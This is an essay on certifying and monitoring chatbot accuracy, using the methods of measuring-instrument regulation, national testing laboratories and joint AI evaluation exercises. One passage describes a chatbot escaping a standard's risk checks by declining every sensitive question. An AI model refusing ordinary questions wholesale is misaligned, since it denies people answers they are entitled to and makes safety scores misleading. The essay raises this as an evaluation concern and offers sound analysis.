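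The sample sizes are reasonable for the pass rates. For training data, people must check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and find at least 96% acceptable. The standard uses simple acceptance, meaning that it compares the measured rate directly with the limit. This does little harm with 4,000 items, because the standard uncertainty from sampling is only 0.3 percentage points. For outputs, Tech Jacks Solutions, a secondary source, gives a sample size of 1,000 questions. The sampling uncertainty would then be about 0.9 points, and a service with a true rate of 89% would pass about one time in six. Marking probably adds more uncertainty than sampling, because two inspectors may disagree about whether an answer harms the national image.

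The standard also requires providers to have two further banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should not. The second bank covers subjects such as China's political system, history, religion and gender. Without it, a service could avoid all 31 risks by declining every sensitive question. Any law that limits false claims would need a similar set of questions that a system must answer.

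### Three ways to write the requirement

The laws and orders described so far use three designs, sometimes in combination. A requirement for the doses that a medicines chatbot gives could take any of these forms:

| Design | Possible requirement | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum error | No more than 1 in 1,000 doses may differ from the official leaflet | Error limits for measuring instruments |
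| Declared value | The provider states the share of correct doses and must meet it when others repeat the test | Accuracy metrics under Article 15 of the AI Act |
| Duty of process | The provider must test doses before each release, record errors and correct them | The accuracy clause in the Chinese standard |

Providers can game all three. With a fixed limit, a provider can tune its system to the test, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. It can also retake the test until the system passes. Suppose a system has a true accuracy of 83%, the limit is 85%, and scores vary between attempts only because of sampling and grading, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Under simple acceptance, the system has a 17% chance of passing on one attempt but a 61% chance of passing at least once in five. Raising the pass mark to 90.1% reduces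 the chance over five attempts to about 0.2%.

A provider that declares its own value can choose an easy test, define "severe" narrowly or attach unrealistic conditions, such as a pharmacist checking every answer. European Union law prohibits such conditions for measuring instruments, which must give a correct result without unreasonable demands on the user. Exaggeration is also hard to punish. If a provider declares 88% and the true figure is 85%, an authority that uses guarded rejection, with the same 3.1-point uncertainty, would reject the claim only about a quarter of the time. Requiring providers to declare a lower bound, like the 83% above, would remove most of the benefit of exaggerating.

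A duty of process is the easiest kind to satisfy without improving anything, but it can cover errors too rare for a test to measure. Providers are unlikely to pay for 300,000 expert checks before each release, but the law can require them to investigate every reported overdose and find out whether the system gives other users the same wrong dose.

The three designs also differ in how they handle errors of unequal harm. The limit for a scale accounts for harm automatically, since an error of 50 g costs the shopper ten times as much as one of 5 g. For generated text, a law would need a separate limit for each class of error, such as 5% for harmless mistakes and 0.1% for dangerous ones. A single overall rate hides the difference. The Chinese standard has this weakness, because it counts an incitement to terrorism and an occupational stereotype each as one unqualified answer. With a declared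 value, the provider defines the classes, so customers need to see the definition, as the Texas settlement requires. For a narrow task like stating doses, a fixed limit for each class combined with a duty to investigate dangerous errors seems best. Nobody could list the classes for a general chatbot, so a declared value for a few well-defined uses is more realistic.

A chatbot may replace a pharmacist's advice, and people make mistakes too, so it seems natural to set the limit at human performance, even though we don't judge scales by comparing them with people who guess weights. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that one could demand more of a system than of a person, for instance because its decisions are harder to contest. If the system does something entirely new, there is no human performance to compare it with, and someone has to judge directly how much harm is tolerable.

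Even where a human baseline exists, a comparison can easily mislead if the error rates are measured in different units. Pieces contrasted its rate of less than 0.1% per summary with studies in which up to 10% of patients' records contained serious factual errors. If a record consists of 100 notes, each with a 0.1% chance of a serious error, about 9.5% of records will contain at least one. The two figures could therefore reflect the same level of accuracy.

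In a fair comparison, people and the system would answer the same questions, and the graders wouldn't know who gave which answer. If the legislator set a fixed limit based on such a comparison, it could choose the people, whereas a provider that declares its own comparison might pick tired or inexperienced ones. The people's score is also uncertain. If pharmacists score 85% with a standard uncertainty of 2 points, independent of the uncertainty in the system's score, the system in the running example would need about 91.1%, instead of 90.1%, to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as accurate as they are.

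## Who could certify accuracy, and how long would a certificate hold?

Customers who read "at least 83% accurate" in an advertisement have to trust whoever ran the test and assume that the product on sale is still the version that was tested. Buyers of scales rarely worry about either, because other organisations check the testers, and seals and re-verification dates limit how far a scale can drift from its certified accuracy.

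### Who checks the laboratory?

A laboratory that calibrates weights normally works to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. The standard requires competent staff, validated methods, traceable references and an evaluation of uncertainty. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or DAkkS in Germany, sends assessors to check this. Accreditation covers only named activities, so a laboratory accredited to calibrate weights can't cite that accreditation for its work on thermometers.

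A certification body decides whether the laboratory's measurements justify a certificate. Where EU law requires an independent assessment, the certification body is a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments.

Laboratories also compare results with one another, which can reveal mistakes that an audit of their paperwork would miss. An organiser sends the same weight to each of them, and they report before seeing anyone else's figures. A common score for such comparisons is

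E = (laboratory's value − reference value) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

where U₁ and U₂ are the expanded uncertainties of the two values. Suppose the reference laboratory finds that a weight is 1.2 mg too heavy, ± 0.3 mg, and a participant finds 2.0 mg, ± 0.4 mg. Then E is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Anything beyond 1 in either direction means that the stated uncertainties don't explain the disagreement, so the participant has either made an error or claimed too small an uncertainty.

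Once a scale has passed verification, a seal protects the parts that could alter its readings. The verification normally ends if the seal is broken or after a set period. In Germany, for example, that period is generally two years for a shop scale.

### Self-assessment and a set of drafts

Most providers of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act will assess their own compliance. For nearly all the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider checks its own documentation and quality system and signs a declaration of conformity. A notified body may have to take part if the system is biometric, and must take part if the system belongs to a regulated product that already requires a notified body. Its certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and five for a regulated product. An ordinary chatbot needs neither a declaration nor a certificate of accuracy.

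Some AI companies hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. To issue one, an auditor examines how the company assigns responsibilities and handles risks. The certificate doesn't show how many of a chatbot's answers are true.

Britain has started to build some of the missing expertise. In January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement, led by NPL, the national measurement institute, with £10.5 million in public funding, according to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*. The centre is meant to do research and help companies develop and pilot AI assurance tools. Its announced tasks don't include certifying products, but its work could eventually produce the reference methods a testing laboratory would need.

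The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two drafts. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to testing language models with automatic benchmarks. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, introduces a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. A hospital and a bank that used this method could reasonably end up with different tests, which suits their needs but makes a common certificate harder to design.

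*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the closest thing to international guidance for independent testers. It represents work by nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that testers define what they are measuring, check automatic graders against people, report uncertainty and keep complete logs. It also advises them to adjust prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, so that they don't tune the prompts to the test questions.

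But the guide explicitly leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. A tester who followed it could produce a well-documented result of 88.2% and still not know whether that justified a certificate. The guide also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which arguably include tests of hallucination rates. These limits are sensible for a first guide, but a certification body would have to address both gaps.

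### The same model in different laboratories

The Network's joint exercises are the nearest equivalent to sending one weight around several laboratories. In the first, in autumn 2024, the US, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Llama-3.1 405B. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0 contains reading questions, some of which the text can't answer, so it partly tests whether a model invents answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

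| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| GSM8K, after joint debugging | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The 6.5-point gap came from differences in how their software extracted the final answer and how much text it let the model write. On SQuAD2.0, they deliberately wrote different prompts. The US team spent extra time on its instructions and had the model reason before answering, while the other two used basic instructions.

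The British and American SQuAD2.0 scores had stated uncertainties of 0.4 and 0.3 points. If these are standard errors, as their size suggests, E is 9.4. Both institutes could have measured correctly, because one used a plain prompt and the other a carefully tuned one. A certificate that listed only "SQuAD2.0: 82.7 ± 0.3" would mislead a customer who wrote plain prompts.

The exercise also gives a rough idea of how much an agreed procedure could reduce uncertainty. The standard deviation between the three institutes was 4.7 points on SQuAD2.0 and 0.9 on GSM8K after debugging. Including 4.7 points in the uncertainty budget in the running example would raise the combined uncertainty from 3.1 to 5.6 points, while including 0.9 would raise it only to 3.2.

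The agreement after debugging is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Singapore had good reason to correct its software, but laboratories that look for bugs mainly when their results differ will tend to agree even if they share a mistake. The Network's later guide creates the same risk by advising testers to check that early results roughly match the developer's published scores. The organiser of a formal comparison would have recorded the 89.9.

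*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) describes a second exercise, which ran tests in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. For the cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and EU teams agreed on a baseline and then varied one setting at a time, as testers do with the influence quantities of a measuring instrument. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect, but a higher temperature made one of the two models less successful. This work helps to show which settings a laboratory must control, but it wasn't designed to show whether laboratories agree.

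A comparison between Singapore and Korea did address that. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, had three models handle 12 office tasks without exposing confidential data. The two institutes used the same models, tasks, marking criteria and grader, but each built its own software, simulated tools and method for limiting long runs. The table shows how many runs were completely correct and completely safe:

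| Tasks written by | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 10 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| Singapore | B | 35 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| Singapore | C | 14 of 60 | 16 of 60 |
| Korea | A | 12 of 56 | 12 of 60 |
| Korea | B | 20 of 55 | 19 of 60 |
| Korea | C | 10 of 52 | 11 of 60 |

Five of the six pairs agree well. The exception is Model B on the Singaporean tasks, which scored 58% in Singapore and 35% in Korea, a gap too large to attribute easily to chance. If the law had required 50%, the model would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea. Nearly all its failures there were errors in the task, not leaks, but the comparison can't show which part of the software caused the difference.

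The results also depended on which runs were counted. Singapore left out 17 runs that hit its limit. If those count as failures, the success rates on the Korean tasks become 20%, 33% and 17% in Singapore, compared with 20%, 32% and 18% in Korea. A written rule for counting unfinished runs would have removed most of the already small disagreement.

These are tests of agents, so the figures don't apply to factual questions. They do suggest that accredited laboratories would need to use the same detailed procedure, and perhaps the same software, before their certificates could be interchangeable. A bug in shared software would affect every laboratory, so someone should occasionally repeat a test with independent code.

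### What would the seal go on?

A consultancy working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots before the November 2026 US midterms. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises an NPR report, gives error rates of one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

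Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, which lets other software send questions to a model, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that its internal comparison of the two interfaces had found similar answers. Either side could be right. If the error rate is near one in three, a tester would need about 680 separate questions on each interface to show that their error rates are within 5 percentage points of each other, or fewer if both receive the same questions.

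Anthropic also said it had recently changed the default instructions on its website to improve responses to requests for voting advice, and Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Both changes may have helped voters, but because of them the October figures may not describe the products people used in November.

A certificate would therefore have to specify much more than a chatbot's name. To identify files, a tester could record each file's *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from its contents. Altering the file would almost certainly change the code.

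| Part of the system | What the certificate could record | What could still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version and hash of the model file | The company that runs it, faults on its servers, or compression to save computing costs |
| Instructions and filters | Hash of the text and code | Additions for certain users or countries |
| Search | A dated copy of the document collection | Everything, if the system searches the live web |
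| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, maximum length | Small differences in how servers process requests, even at temperature zero |

The International Network's guide asks testers to record most of these details, and warns that the same model can give materially different results when different companies run it. But an outside tester can't calculate the hash of a model on someone else's servers, so the provider would have to report it, or an auditor with access would have to confirm it.

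Physically locking the system, as a seal locks a scale's adjustment screw, would often be a bad idea. A search index sealed in August would still contain that month's voting deadlines after a state had changed them. A provider that learned of a false murder accusation shouldn't have to wait for a new certificate before blocking it. It makes more sense to copy the rule for software in measuring instruments, which requires any intervention to leave evidence. The provider could keep a log that nobody can secretly edit, and the certificate would state which entries require a new test.

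### When does a new version need a new test?

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Adding medical advice to a recruitment tool would clearly qualify. Replacing the model is harder to classify, because it affects compliance only if accuracy is no longer "appropriate", and the provider would have to do much of the new assessment to find that out.

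A provider could avoid some of this difficulty by planning the change. Its initial assessment could state that it will replace the model only if the new one passes the same test and makes no additional dangerous errors. The Act explicitly exempts planned changes to systems that keep learning in use, and its general definition seems broad enough to cover a planned replacement too. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts such plans for medical devices that use AI. The plan would need to include a real test, because a provider that wrote only "we may install any better model" could claim that any replacement was planned.

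The repeated test must also separate the effect of the new version from the system's ordinary inconsistency. Suppose two systems each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly on average. One always fails the same 20, while the other has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly in each run. Over five runs, the first gets the same 80 questions right every time, while the second gets only about 33 questions right all five times. Between two runs of the second system, about 32 answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, even though the system is unchanged.

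The first system is easier to make safe, because its provider can find the 20 questions and block them or send them to a person. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses the same distinction to argue that an accuracy score isn't enough. It reports more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, tested as agents, with each task repeated five times. The same agent often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on another under identical conditions. On 45 of 79 hacking tasks in the Network's third exercise, one model likewise succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others.

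Between early 2024 and late 2025, the models in the Princeton study became steadily more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and a chatbot answering one question has fewer chances to make a mistake than an agent taking twenty steps. Still, a provider can't assume that a more accurate new version is also more consistent, so it should run both the old and new versions several times.

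Fourteen models from three companies in about two years also show how badly a four-year certificate fits this market.

### What a test report would contain

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory's report must state that the results relate only to the items tested. For a scale, this means the one with that serial number. For a medicines chatbot, a usable report might contain the following, with figures from the running example where there are any:

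| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Public website, logged-out user, model version, hashes, test dates |
| Measurand | Share of answers that agree with the official leaflets on a stated date |
| Questions | 1,000, with their source, language and subjects |
| Procedure | Settings, attempts per question, rule for unfinished or declined answers |
| Grader | Version, sensitivity of 98%, specificity of 70%, number of expert marks |
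| Result | 88.2% ± 6 points (k = 2), with the uncertainty budget and the decision rule |
| Errors | Counts for each class of harm, and how often answers changed between runs |
| Validity | Expiry date and the changes that require a new test |

The report should come with *item-level data*, meaning each question, the exact conditions, the answer and its mark. An expert needs this data, not just an average, to look for errors in the answer key, and the next tester needs it to compare a new version with the old one question by question.

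*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that published scores should normally come with item-level data. Its authors have collected more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models in one format, so the practical obstacles seem manageable. According to the Princeton researchers, NIST's draft guide also advises testers to consider reporting results for individual items, and it treats releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

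Publishing the questions would spoil a sealed test, so a laboratory could publish only a code number and a mark for each question. Outsiders could then recalculate the uncertainty and compare versions, though they couldn't check the answer key. The certification body could hold the full data until the questions are retired.

### Could monitoring replace the certificate?

Continuous testing might suit a product that changes every few weeks. Collecting the answers is easy. Fortune (2025) reported that a team at MIT put 12,000 questions about the US election to a dozen language models almost every day from July to November 2024 and gathered more than 16 million responses. Marking that many answers is expensive, so a monitor of factual accuracy would need a calibrated grader or a much smaller sample.

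Suppose experts check 300 random answers a week, 5% of answers are normally wrong, and 27 or more errors in a week trigger an alarm. Chance alone would trigger a false alarm about once every several years. If a new model doubled the error rate to 10%, there would be about a 75% chance of an alarm in the first week and about a 94% chance within two weeks. A certificate with a two-year expiry date provides no comparable way to detect such a change.

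The same monitor is nearly useless for rare errors. If dangerous mistakes rose from 1 in 1,000 answers to 2 in 1,000, the experts would see one roughly every twelve days instead of roughly every three weeks. They would need more than half a year to be reasonably sure that anything had changed, and by then the provider might have replaced the model again. Reports from users and pharmacists would probably reveal the problem sooner.

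Monitoring has other weaknesses. A provider that recognises the monitor's account can give it better answers, so the questions should come from ordinary accounts that the provider can't link to the monitor. One account may not be enough, since Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that chatbots' answers about elections can differ between users. A monitor that tracks only the error rate can also miss other problems. States United's *AI and Elections* found that chatbots had become more accurate on voters' questions, in some cases making no errors, but referred people to their state's official election website less than half the time.

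Monitoring also can't protect the first users, because it can't start until the product is on sale. A medicines chatbot should therefore have a short-term, conditional certificate before then. The certificate could lapse after six months, or earlier if the provider makes a change outside its plan, stops the weekly checks or fails to investigate an alarm. Nobody could test a general chatbot in advance on everything people ask, so published monitoring of a few important subjects would be more informative than a certificate for the whole product.
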